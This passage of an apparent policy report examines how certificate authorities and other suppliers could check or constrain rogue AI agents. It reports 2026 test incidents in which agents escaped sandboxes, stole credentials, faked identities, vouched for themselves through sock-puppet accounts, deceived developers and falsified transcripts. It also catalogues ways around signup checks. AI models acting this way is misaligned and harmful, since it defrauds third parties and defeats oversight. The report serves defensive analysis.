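3. The software publishes its answer at an agreed place on the website or in the domain's DNS records.
4. The CA looks for the answer there. If it finds it, the applicant must control the site or the domain.
5. The CA issues the certificate, and the software installs it.
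6. The software renews the certificate before it expires. ISRG's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* suggests doing this about two-thirds of the way through its lifetime.

No person has to do anything at any step, and Let's Encrypt charges nothing.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation of CAs and browser makers, sets the minimum rules for this process. Browser makers can stop trusting a CA that breaks the rules, which would make its certificates nearly useless. Under the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a CA must repeat most checks of domain control from at least four other places on the internet, and from at least five starting December 15, 2026. This makes it harder for an attacker who has diverted some internet traffic to get a certificate for somebody else's site.

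The CA/Browser Forum's rules require a certificate applicant to be a person or a legal entity. If a device sends the request, the applicant is whoever controls the device. A rogue agent with no helper therefore has no valid applicant behind it, but the CA would not find that out. Aas (2015), then ISRG's executive director, explained in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that a domain-validated certificate gives no information about who runs the site.

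Sometimes the CA doesn't deal with the site's operator. DreamHost's *Let's Encrypt Terms of Service* explains that the web host accepts the CA's agreement on behalf of its customers and is the named party to it. A host can also use a wildcard certificate, which covers all the subdomains directly under one domain, so an agent with a page on a host's subdomain may not need its own certificate.

CAs that issue automatically may also have little to tell investigators. Let's Encrypt has deleted the email addresses it had collected through ACME and no longer links new ones to its records of issued certificates, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Let's Encrypt ends expiration notification emails, citing privacy, cost, and complexity*. Investigators still request information, and ISRG's *Legal Transparency Report* (2026) lists 16 criminal subpoenas and two court orders that ISRG complied with in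 one reporting period. For a rogue agent, the most useful information might be the network address from which it requested the certificate, which would lead investigators to its host.

A certificate doesn't require a domain. Let's Encrypt made certificates for IP addresses generally available in January 2026 (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). They last 160 hours, because IP addresses change hands more often than domains. Their ordinary uses include securing connections to short-lived cloud servers (Let's Encrypt, 2025).

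### Certificates that name their owner

If a customer asks for a certificate that names an organisation or a person, the CA has to check that name. The CA/Browser Forum lets a CA verify an organisation through government records, a reliable commercial database, a site visit or a letter from someone such as a lawyer or accountant. The CA must also confirm the request through a phone number or address that it has verified independently of the applicant.

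Before issuing a certificate that names an individual, the CA needs a copy of a valid government photo ID that clearly shows the applicant's face, and evidence of their address. It must also confirm the request with the applicant. This is stricter than ordinary signup at any of the three largest cloud providers. A rogue agent with no helper could not pass this check honestly, but it can avoid it by requesting a certificate that doesn't name the holder.

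Honest customers also have little reason to buy a certificate that names them. Browsers used to show the company's name in the address bar for "extended validation" certificates, which require the most thorough checks. Chrome and Firefox moved the name to a less prominent panel in 2019, partly because research suggested that few people noticed it. A bakery that submits its company papers now gets the same encryption and almost the same appearance in the browser as one that doesn't. Some companies still buy identified certificates because a customer or an internal policy requires them, but so many legitimate sites lack them that a missing name is no reason for suspicion.

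### When a CA must revoke

A CA can cancel a certificate before it expires by adding it to a published list of revoked certificates. Anyone can report a problem with a certificate, and within 24 hours the CA must investigate and send preliminary findings to the customer and the person who reported it. The CA/Browser Forum sets different deadlines for revocation depending on the reason.

| Deadline | Examples of grounds |
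|---|---|
| 24 hours | The customer asks; somebody else has obtained the secret key; the proof of domain control was unreliable |
| 5 days | The customer misused the certificate or seriously broke the CA's agreement; a court took away the right to the domain; information in the certificate is wrong |
| No duty to revoke | The certificate was issued for 7 days or less |

Criminal use gives a CA clear grounds to revoke a certificate. Let's Encrypt's *Subscriber Agreement* (2026) allows it to do so without notice if it decides that the certificate is being used for phishing, fraud or malware. The grounds are more technical for a rogue agent that avoids such crimes. Its certificate arguably breaks the rules because no person or legal entity applied for it, which would give the CA five days to revoke it. But somebody would first have to show that nobody was behind the server, and a CA has no obvious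 way to do that.

Revocation works only if the visitor's browser detects it. The CA/Browser Forum recommends that software check whether a certificate has been revoked but does not require it. Checking each certificate with the CA slows down browsing and reveals to the CA which sites people visit, so browsers rely largely on lists downloaded in advance, which may be incomplete. McPherrin calls revocation "an unreliable system" that leaves many users exposed until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days. He works for a CA that was promoting shorter-lived certificates as the remedy, but he was also admitting a weakness in its main sanction.

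The deadlines are slow for phishing. The phishing domains that Nosyk and colleagues studied lasted about an hour after appearing on a blocklist, so the site would often be gone long before a five-day deadline. Five days is more reasonable for a rogue agent that wants to run the same shop for a year. However, the agent would still control the domain after losing its certificate, and could prove that control to another CA.

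### Shorter lifetimes

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted for Apple's proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages, with 25 of the 30 participating CAs in favour (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). Let's Encrypt is moving ahead of the common timetable and in October confirmed its next step in *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

| From | Longest lifetime any CA may offer | Let's Encrypt's default | Longest time any CA may reuse a domain check |
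|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 90 days | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 90 days | 200 days |
| February 10, 2027 | 200 days | 64 days | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 64 days | 100 days |
| February 16, 2028 | 100 days | 45 days | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 45 days | 10 days |

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key and bring the customer back to the CA more often. A site that renews two-thirds of the way through each certificate's life makes about six requests a year with 90-day certificates, 12 with 45-day ones and 82 with the optional 160-hour ones.

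A CA can refuse any of these requests, and refusal would be more reliable than revocation because browsers reject expired certificates without consulting any list. If no CA would renew a site's certificate, visitors would start seeing warnings within 47 days under the 2029 limit, compared with up to 398 days under the old one.

But the CA learns almost nothing new at each renewal, because it only checks again that the applicant controls the domain. An agent that still controls its domain will pass. If the registrar had suspended the domain, the agent would fail the check, but the suspension would already have taken the site offline.

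The short lifetimes also push everybody towards automation. Let's Encrypt chose 90-day certificates in 2015 partly to "strongly encourage automation" while leaving manual renewal possible, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. DigiCert, a large commercial CA, says that 47-day certificates make automation essential. The CA/Browser Forum is also ending the remaining phone-based methods of proving domain control in March 2027 and the email-based methods in March 2028. These are the methods most likely to involve a person, although an agent could probably answer an email.

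ISRG is helping to standardise another method, in which the customer creates one DNS entry and leaves it in place for every later renewal. Alice's forgotten agent could then keep its certificate for as long as the domain and the server lasted, even if neither she nor the agent thought about it. Frequent renewal would become a useful control only if CAs had a reason to refuse and a way to learn of it between requests.

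### Should CAs police their customers?

Let's Encrypt could refuse more applicants than it does, because its agreement lets it turn down any request for any lawful reason. From 2015 it checked each domain against Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous sites that browsers use to warn users, and refused those on the list. It stopped in January 2019. Let's Encrypt explained that domain-validated certificates exist only to protect data traveling between a site and its visitors, and that it could not accurately judge whether a site's content was safe.

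Aas made the fuller case in 2015, while the check was still in place. A CA sees a site only briefly, when it issues a certificate, and the content can change an hour later. Google and Microsoft constantly scan the web and can warn users about a single bad page, which a certificate cannot do. An attacker refused by one CA can go to another, so how well the worst CA checks matters more than how well the best one does.

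He also worried about censorship. He expected that as encryption became normal, sites would be unable to exist without a certificate. A CA that refused one by mistake could then silence an honest publisher.

Critics pointed out that many phishing sites had certificates. Netcraft, a British internet security company, blocked phishing on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates in the first three months of 2017. Two CAs, Let's Encrypt and Comodo, had issued the certificates for 96 percent of these sites. Netcraft argued that CAs could automatically prevent much of this misuse because it was foreseeable.

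Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, which sells certificates, found a case where misuse was especially foreseeable. Let's Encrypt had issued 15,270 certificates containing the word "PayPal" in about a year, and he estimated from a sample of 1,000 domains that 14,766 went to phishing sites, according to Slashdot's *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites*. If his estimate is right, refusing every name containing "PayPal" would have denied certificates to about 29 phishing sites for each harmless one. Lynch did not blame Let's Encrypt.

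These figures are evidence against part of the argument about visibility, since a CA can read the name on a request without looking at the site. They are weaker evidence of how much harm a refusal would have prevented, because browsers in 2017 did little to discourage people from visiting unencrypted sites, and many phishers could have managed without a certificate. A refusal would hurt phishers more today, but it would also do more harm to a legitimate business, such as a bakery, that was wrongly refused, as Aas had predicted.

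CAs must already have procedures for giving "high risk" certificate requests extra scrutiny. The CA/Browser Forum gives examples, such as names likely to attract phishers and names the CA has previously rejected, but each CA sets its own criteria. The extra scrutiny is only meant to ensure that the request is properly verified, so a phisher who controls a suspicious domain might still pass.

US sanctions law bars Let's Encrypt from serving certain people and organisations, regardless of its views on policing. In 2026 it added a clause about this to its agreement, but the clause worried users, so Let's Encrypt apologised for the wording and replaced it. It said it would continue to serve non-governmental users in several heavily sanctioned countries, where legal exemptions allow it. A similar ban on serving rogue agents would be hard to apply, because a CA that checks only domains rarely knows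 who its customers are.

The critics' proposals would not help much with rogue agents either. A filter for famous brands would stop an agent from imitating PayPal, but not from selling translations under an invented name. To refuse the translation site a certificate, a CA would have to treat the lack of a human owner as grounds for refusal, and then identify the businesses without one.

### Looking for agents in the public logs

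Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. A team led by Google introduced it in 2013 because a CA could issue a false certificate, for example for a bank's domain, without the bank knowing. Let's Encrypt notes that browsers now generally reject certificates that are missing from the logs. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request, and companies can search them for names that resemble their own. Such logs also make counts like Lynch's possible.

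An investigator who already knows one of an agent's domains could use the logs to see when that domain first received a certificate, which CA issued it and what other names the certificate covers. Those names might reveal more of the agent's sites.

Finding an unknown agent is much harder. A domain-validated certificate contains a domain name, a key and some dates, but nothing about the owner. An agent that renews its certificate automatically looks like any other site that does, and an agent covered by its host's wildcard certificate may not appear under its own name in certificate transparency logs.

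Suppose that CAs log 10 million certificates in a day and that 100 of them belong to rogue agents. Even a detector that caught 90 percent of the agents and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the other certificates would produce 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Investigators would have to examine more than 1,100 sites for each agent they found, and the certificates would give them little help in distinguishing the agents' sites from the rest.

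### How much hold a CA has over an agent

CAs have less influence over an autonomous agent than registrars or cloud providers do. An agent can do without a certificate if nobody needs to visit it, and a rogue agent can pass a CA's usual check as easily as a person or a company's server can. Losing a certificate also does less damage than losing a domain or a server. The agent keeps running, and some visitors will still reach it because their browser missed the revocation or they ignored the warning.

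A common control is easier to apply across CAs than across registrars or cloud providers, because a few browser makers can impose a rule on every publicly trusted CA in the world. No one has comparable power over cloud providers, and ICANN's contracts do not cover country-code domains. Aas's point that attackers can go to another CA is a good argument against one CA acting alone, but a weaker one against a rule that binds them all. The CA/Browser Forum recently used such a rule to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates.

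Browser makers could in principle demand a verified owner for every certificate, since the identity checks already exist, but this would have very serious drawbacks. Volunteers, small businesses and dissidents would have to identify themselves or leave their visitors unprotected, and free automatic certificates would probably disappear. Hosts might respond by putting more customers under their own certificates. The CA would then verify the host and learn nothing about the agent.

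## Test results and incidents involving real accounts

Most supplier checks predate AI agents that could reliably fill in a web form. Researchers have since tested agents on simplified versions of the tasks involved. In July 2026, agents also opened real accounts and took over other people's during cybersecurity tests unrelated to signup.

### Scores on the replication tests

The main public figures come from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that AISI built to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time by summer 2025. AISI gives no separate score for passing an identity check.

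The strongest models did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and keep access to it. This pattern is a concern for anyone relying on signup checks, which apply at the stages where the models did best.

AISI warns that a model that passes RepliBench's simplified tasks might still fail in a real setting. In the same report, it judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world. AISI keeps the details of its riskier tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge how closely a RepliBench signup resembles a real one.

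A real agent would also have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. If, for illustration, a model had a 60 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.13). With ten attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 75 percent. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, so it is too high if the agent faces the same obstacle each time, such as a card check when it has no working payment card.

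The scores are also more than a year old. No headline on AISI's blog up to October 26, 2026 announced newer RepliBench results, but other posts there suggest that models would score higher now. AISI found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can finish alone was doubling every few months, and that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power.

Openly published models matter most for an agent that carries its own weights. The Trends Report puts them four to eight months behind the best closed models. If the same gap holds for replication tasks, open models matched the best closed models' summer 2025 scores by about April 2026.

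Neither RepliBench nor METR's 2023 tests measured how often an agent can get an account from a live provider with all its defences switched on. Those defences include a fraud score, staff who review quota requests and an abuse team that may close the account a week later. Outside testers would struggle to measure this because they can't see the fraud score and would break the provider's terms by signing up under false details. A provider could measure it quite easily by letting an agent apply a thousand times and recording which check stopped each attempt. The results would also allow a rough estimate of what a working account costs an agent, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many attempts fail.

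There is even less evidence on whether agents can financially support themselves. AISI examined more than 1,000 public software interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the tools worked. The trend shows that people are giving agents the power to move money, but not that an agent can earn enough to pay for its own server.

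### Three sets of incidents in July 2026

Within about three weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or companies during cybersecurity tests. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, such as finding a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

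| | AISI's test | OpenAI's test | Tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Allowed on purpose | Agents broke out to get it | Left open by mistake |
| Main outside target | Volunteers on a software project | Hugging Face | Three organisations |
| Accounts used | New ones, some of them later shared | Other people's | At least one, for uploading malware |
| First public disclosure | August 4 | July 16 | July 30 |

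Nobody had authorised what these agents did outside the tests, and nobody in charge of them noticed for several days. They were not quite rogue agents, because each ran on its tester's machines and the tester could stop it. These incidents are the best available evidence of how a capable agent behaves when it tries to get an account.

### Opening accounts on real platforms

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models between July 25 and 28. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, about one in five of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

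In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a software project whose volunteers had no connection to the exercise. The agent decided to get malicious code into the project and needed an account to propose the change. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent opened a GitHub account and submitted the code, then opened a second account to pose as a reviewer who had approved the code. It also used invented names to email the project's maintainers.

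The agent used anonymising tools to get past GitHub's bot detection, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. GitHub has since confirmed to AISI that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service.

The PurpleUrchin miners had already got past GitHub's signup with much simpler software, but their accounts only had to last long enough to use up some free computing. Mythos 5's accounts, by contrast, replied to another user who warned that the code was malware. The first account denied it, the second backed up the denial, and the first thanked the second for its "independent verification". The agent had timed the second account's comment to look like a stranger's opinion. A fraud check that looks for bulk signups would find little to flag in two accounts that hold conversations.

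GPT-5.6 Sol dealt with suppliers closer to those a self-sufficient agent would use. It registered accounts with six providers of domain name and tunnelling services, getting past four CAPTCHAs in the process, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A tunnelling service makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. The agent used one to put a server holding attack code online, but the attack did not work. OpenAI (2026) confirms the registrations and adds that the agent tried to get around account-recovery procedures and request limits, but does not say whether it succeeded.

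In a 2023 test, GPT-4 had enlisted a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. That test is now of historical interest only.

These reports don't mention any of the providers asking for a payment card, a phone code or an identity document. They also don't describe an agent renting a server, which the agents didn't need because they already had AISI's machines to run on. The incident is therefore good evidence against relying on CAPTCHAs and bot detection, but almost no evidence about card checks or GPU quotas.

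The reports also give the number of successes but not failures. Six registrations could have taken six attempts or sixty, so the reports don't show how well the checks worked.

### Simulated repeats of the AISI incident

AISI later examined how readily other models would do the same thing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent is stuck on a cybersecurity challenge and could attack an outsider to solve it. Everything was simulated, with another AI model producing the replies from websites and tools. One stage of the attack was creating a fake identity, and the last was trying to deliver malicious code.

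| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason for not attacking in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
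| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well attack.

In one run, Mythos 5 dropped the plan after it failed to get a working email account and a CAPTCHA blocked its GitHub signup. This is a rare published example of signup checks stopping a capable agent that was otherwise willing to continue. The run suggests that an obstacle at signup can make an agent change its plans, but it can't show how strong GitHub's real CAPTCHA is, because a simulator generated the reply in which the CAPTCHA held.

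Some of the percentages are open to doubt. GPT-6 Astra described the results it received as fabricated in 89 percent of its runs, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models often produced text suggesting that their conduct was being tested, so their low scores may partly reflect better behaviour under suspected testing. Such text appeared in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs.

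Järviniemi and colleagues also restarted the original incident from just before the attack, after editing the agent's notes to make clear that the project's maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked every time. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. But when they stopped and asked it directly, the model often answered that an attack would harm a real person. A supplier should therefore be wary of any check that depends on an agent's honesty, such as a signup form box for declaring that the applicant is an AI.

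### Using accounts that already existed

Many of the agents in July never had to sign up for anything. In a separate run of AISI's test, a Mythos 5 agent deliberately left the login details of its GitHub account in a public place, and agents in later runs found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub token left by another company's agent. One successful signup thus served several agents, including one from a competitor, so a new agent does not always have to pass the signup check itself.

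OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible. On July 8, agents got onto the internet through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages, then looked for information about the test at Hugging Face. On July 10, according to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the credentials worked and posted them on a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

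About 1,200 agents used that board, including the 700 or so that joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between July 11 and 13, the attacking agents used the borrowed accounts and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on 41 of the company's production servers.

The agents also used four accounts on four other services, again with credentials exposed online. According to OpenAI's public updates on the incident (OpenAI, 2026), the agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI found a few more such cases in other evaluations.

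At least one of the affected companies, Modal, is a cloud provider. Modal said that its own infrastructure was not at fault and that the agents had exploited a flaw in someone else's code, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

Agents had already used someone else's account for hosting in May. According to OpenAI, during an unrelated training run they found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used one to put a small program online there. In effect, they got hosting without a signup form, a card or a CAPTCHA. The only check they faced was whether the token was valid, because the account's real owner had already passed Hugging Face's signup checks.

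OpenAI describes only one new account being created in the weeks before the attack, and it was on OpenAI's own network. In June, an agent gave itself administrator rights over the package service and created a permanent user there.

Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for OpenAI, also involved existing accounts. Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real domain, and a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. According to OpenAI, one of its models broke into the real website, found credentials and used them to operate the site.

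Anthropic's incidents had a similar cause. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the outside company running the tests had misconfigured them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and a later Anthropic review covers four.

In one of the Anthropic incidents, an agent uploaded malware to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI accepts uploads only from registered accounts, so the agent must have opened an account or found one. The Record reported the upload but not how the agent got the account. If the agent opened it, the incident would be another case, like the GitHub signups, of an agent passing a live check.

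The break-ins at Hugging Face and the other organisations are closer to tests of agents spreading to compromised machines than to tests of signup. Identity checks on new customers would not have affected them, because the agents got in through existing customers.

### Who noticed

In AISI's test, the first outsider known to have raised the alarm was an ordinary GitHub user, who suspected the code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned the project that it was malware. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI acknowledges that several cases were close calls that depended on people being alert.

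AISI found out on July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which the agent was using to get around restrictions at GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then told GitHub, which helped remove what the agent had left behind. AISI does not say whether GitHub had already noticed anything wrong with the accounts. OpenAI does not report that any of the domain or tunnelling providers objected to GPT-5.6 Sol.

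Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and credits the company's own AI tools with much of the detection. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side only on July 19, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On June 27 a monitoring tool reported agents scanning its research network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents overloaded and crashed the package service, OpenAI discovered the unauthorised user and took the service offline. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

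OpenAI itself identified the four accounts on other services during its investigation, and it has been notifying the companies concerned. An agent with a valid credential may have looked like an ordinary customer to those companies, particularly if it only read files.

The testers had transcripts of what each agent did and, in many cases, of its reasoning, which a supplier would not have. Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that this search flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

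Even these records have weaknesses. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it had to rely on AI tools it describes as often unreliable for much of the reading. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack look like part of the exercise.

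An AI company could search the requests of a rogue agent that rented the company's model, but no one would have such a record for an agent that ran its own copy of the model weights. The first warning about that agent would have to come from a supplier or a victim.

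## Known ways around the checks

Criminals already get past customer checks in several well-documented ways, and an agent could in principle use any of them. Most of these methods defeat only some of the controls.

| Way around | What it gets past | What can still stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| False or borrowed identity | Name and contact checks at signup | Low quotas; closing the account |
| A person acting as the customer | Identity checks, card checks and CAPTCHAs | Tracing the person, who can also withdraw |
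| Somebody else's account | All signup checks, and often low quotas | The owner or the provider revoking access |
| A reseller or host that does not ask | The large providers' signup checks | The companies that supply the host |
| Cryptocurrency | The bank's identity check | The seller's own checks; closing the account |
| Spreading without an account | Every check on customers | The security of devices and networks |

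### False and borrowed identities

A rogue agent with no helper would have to sign up under an invented name or with a real person's details. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 23.9 million people, about 9 percent of US residents aged 16 or over, were victims of identity theft in 2021. Thieves usually misused an account the victim already had, such as a credit card, and much less often opened a new one in the victim's name, as an agent might at a cloud provider.

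The survey probably misses many false signups at web hosts, though. People often discover a loan taken out in their name when the lender asks for repayment, but they may never get a bill for a free hosting account. If the customer is invented, there may be no victim to report the false signup.

Whether a false identity passes depends on what the supplier checks it against. A form that only records a name will accept any plausible one. A supplier that checks the name against a database of real people should catch an invented customer, but may miss one who uses a real person's details. Some banks therefore compare an identity document with a live picture of the applicant. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned that banks were reporting more suspected fraud involving AI-generated media, some of it aimed at identity checks. A document check would still be a bigger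 obstacle than the email and phone codes that most cloud providers and registrars rely on.

An account opened under a false name also has no billing history, so it starts with the low quotas that limit a weights-carrying agent. Against a scaffold-only agent, the main remaining control is the provider's ability to close the account, and false details usually give the provider grounds to do so.

### People who act as the customer

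A human helper can get past nearly all the signup checks. Some helpers know what they are doing and others do not.

Police know this problem from money laundering, where "money mules" receive stolen funds in their own bank accounts and pass them on for criminals. Some mules are paid accomplices, while others believe they have found an ordinary job. In a 2023 operation coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency, police identified nearly 11,000 mules and arrested about 1,000 people. Banks had presumably checked most of these mules' identities correctly. The checks did not prevent the laundering, but they helped police find the people involved.

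An agent with money might be able to hire such people itself. Qu and colleagues point out that agents can already use online platforms to pay people for tasks in the physical world, and they worry that a self-funding agent could recruit people for illegal work the same way. Someone hired for what looks like office work might not realise that the employer is a program.

Relying on people has drawbacks for the agent. Each helper could talk to the police, lose interest or close the account, and a helper who never knew about the agent may cooperate as soon as an investigator explains. Recruiting people is also slower than filling in forms. If every new copy needed an account in a different person's name, the number of copies could grow only as fast as the agent found willing people. A provider can help slow this growth by limiting how many accounts one person may hold, which is much easier once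 it has verified the person's identity.

### Accounts taken from others

Taking over an existing account is the method with the best evidence of use by AI agents, since OpenAI's agents did it at Hugging Face and several other services in July 2026.

An established account has already passed the signup checks and may also have a long billing history and high quotas. It may already have permission to rent GPUs, which weakens the control that otherwise works best against an agent carrying its own weights. Human thieves have long sought computing power. Google Cloud examined 50 recently compromised customer servers in 2021 and found that intruders had used 86 percent of them to mine cryptocurrency.

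When an agent uses a stolen account, the account's owner can still stop it and has good reason to. Someone whose account suddenly rents a dozen GPUs will see the bill, if not a warning before it, and can revoke the stolen credential. An account opened under a false name has no such owner. But the bill is a poor way to detect a scaffold-only agent, because one more small server in a large company's account could go unnoticed for months, much as a forgotten agent of the company's own might.

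Providers can reduce the damage without identifying anyone. They can issue credentials that expire, limit what each credential allows, and request a second confirmation before an account rents an expensive machine. If the account is stolen, that request would normally go to the real owner.

### Resellers and hosts that do not ask

An agent refused by a careful provider can look for a less careful one. Some small hosts and resellers ask few questions because they lack staff or want the business. Others, known as bulletproof hosts, knowingly rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. A law requiring providers to identify their customers would push careless providers to improve, at least in the country that passed it, but would have much less effect on companies that already break the law.

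These hosts depend on other companies for internet connections, addresses and often data centre space. In November 2008, two network companies cut off a Californian host that spam gangs relied on, and worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight. The cutoff achieved more than China's restrictions on .cn names did, but the spammers rebuilt and volumes recovered over the following months.

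In November 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advised internet providers to filter traffic from bulletproof hosts and to find out more about their own customers. Filtering would hinder an agent on such a host that needed to reach ordinary websites. It could also block the host's innocent customers, so a provider needs good evidence before it acts.

How much lax hosts help a weights-carrying agent depends mainly on their GPU capacity, because ordinary servers can't run a large model at a useful speed. A scaffold-only agent could use almost any of these hosts, but it would still need an account with an AI company, which a lax host doesn't help it get.

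### Paying with cryptocurrency

A card payment indirectly links the customer to someone a bank has identified. Cryptocurrency can break that link, because spending from a wallet requires only its secret key, which a program can hold as easily as a person can.

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent with no person behind it would be limited to suppliers that accept digital payments, because it has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account. In their account of how such an agent could work, customers pay it in cryptocurrency, which it spends on the two things it needs most, access to a model and rented servers. Some suppliers of each already accept digital payments, and Qu and colleagues expect newer payment systems to let software authorise purchases without a human.

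This dependence also gives governments and suppliers a way to intervene. Only some cloud providers sell computing for cryptocurrency, so a government could ask those companies for stricter checks first. A host can accept cryptocurrency and still ask for a passport or set a quota. Nosyk and colleagues found mixed results for domain registrars, so it is unclear whether accepting cryptocurrency itself attracts abuse.

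Nobody can close a cryptocurrency wallet the way a bank closes an account. But most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, and in many countries the exchanges that swap them for ordinary money must identify their customers. The companies behind some dollar-linked tokens can also freeze them. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should attach duties to an agent's assets, including a power to freeze or seize them. This would probably work much better on money that passes through one of these companies than on money the agent holds itself.

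The agent's developer may also remain easier to find than the agent. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: the copies could each keep their own earnings, share one wallet with the developer, or keep a private wallet and pay the developer a share of the surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since they give somebody a reason to build the agent. In those cases investigators would have payments to follow and a person to question. A developer who controlled a shared wallet could also cut off the agent's funds by emptying it.

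### What still prevents an agent from paying its own way

Paying in cryptocurrency is only useful to an agent that has some. Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods, and named several obstacles:

- **Finishing paid work.** On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, one leading agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to an acceptable standard.
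- **Making a profit.** An agent can finish a job and still lose money on it, and no comprehensive benchmark measured income and running costs together.
- **Staying reliable.** A small mistake early in a long job can spread through everything that follows.
- **Adapting.** An agent that rewrites its own instructions or code to keep up with a changing market may break something that used to work.

The first figure dates from 2025, and agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so it probably understates what they can earn now. The point about profit is less out of date. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that, according to its developer, costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. These are different systems, but if the blogging agent had cost that much to run, it would have had about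 $32 left to pay for its server, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts.

Existing agents that hold their own wallets mostly depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty cryptocurrency tokens, so they are vulnerable when a platform changes its rules. Qu and colleagues think these problems will delay self-supporting agents but not prevent them. An agent needs to be profitable at only one job, and it could shut down most of its operations between profitable periods.

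An agent trying to maximise income may find that crime pays better than honest work. Turning to crime would make it easier to catch in one respect, because victims of fraud and spam complain to hosts and registrars.

### Spreading without an account

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. It does not rent the machines, so its spread involves no signup form, payment card or quota. Researchers have started to test whether an AI model could copy itself between machines in this way.

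*AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (Euronews, 2026) describes a test in which Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, planted security flaws in the target computers. Palisade reported in May 2026 that the best model it tested could break into another computer and install a working copy of an openly published model there in 81 percent of attempts.

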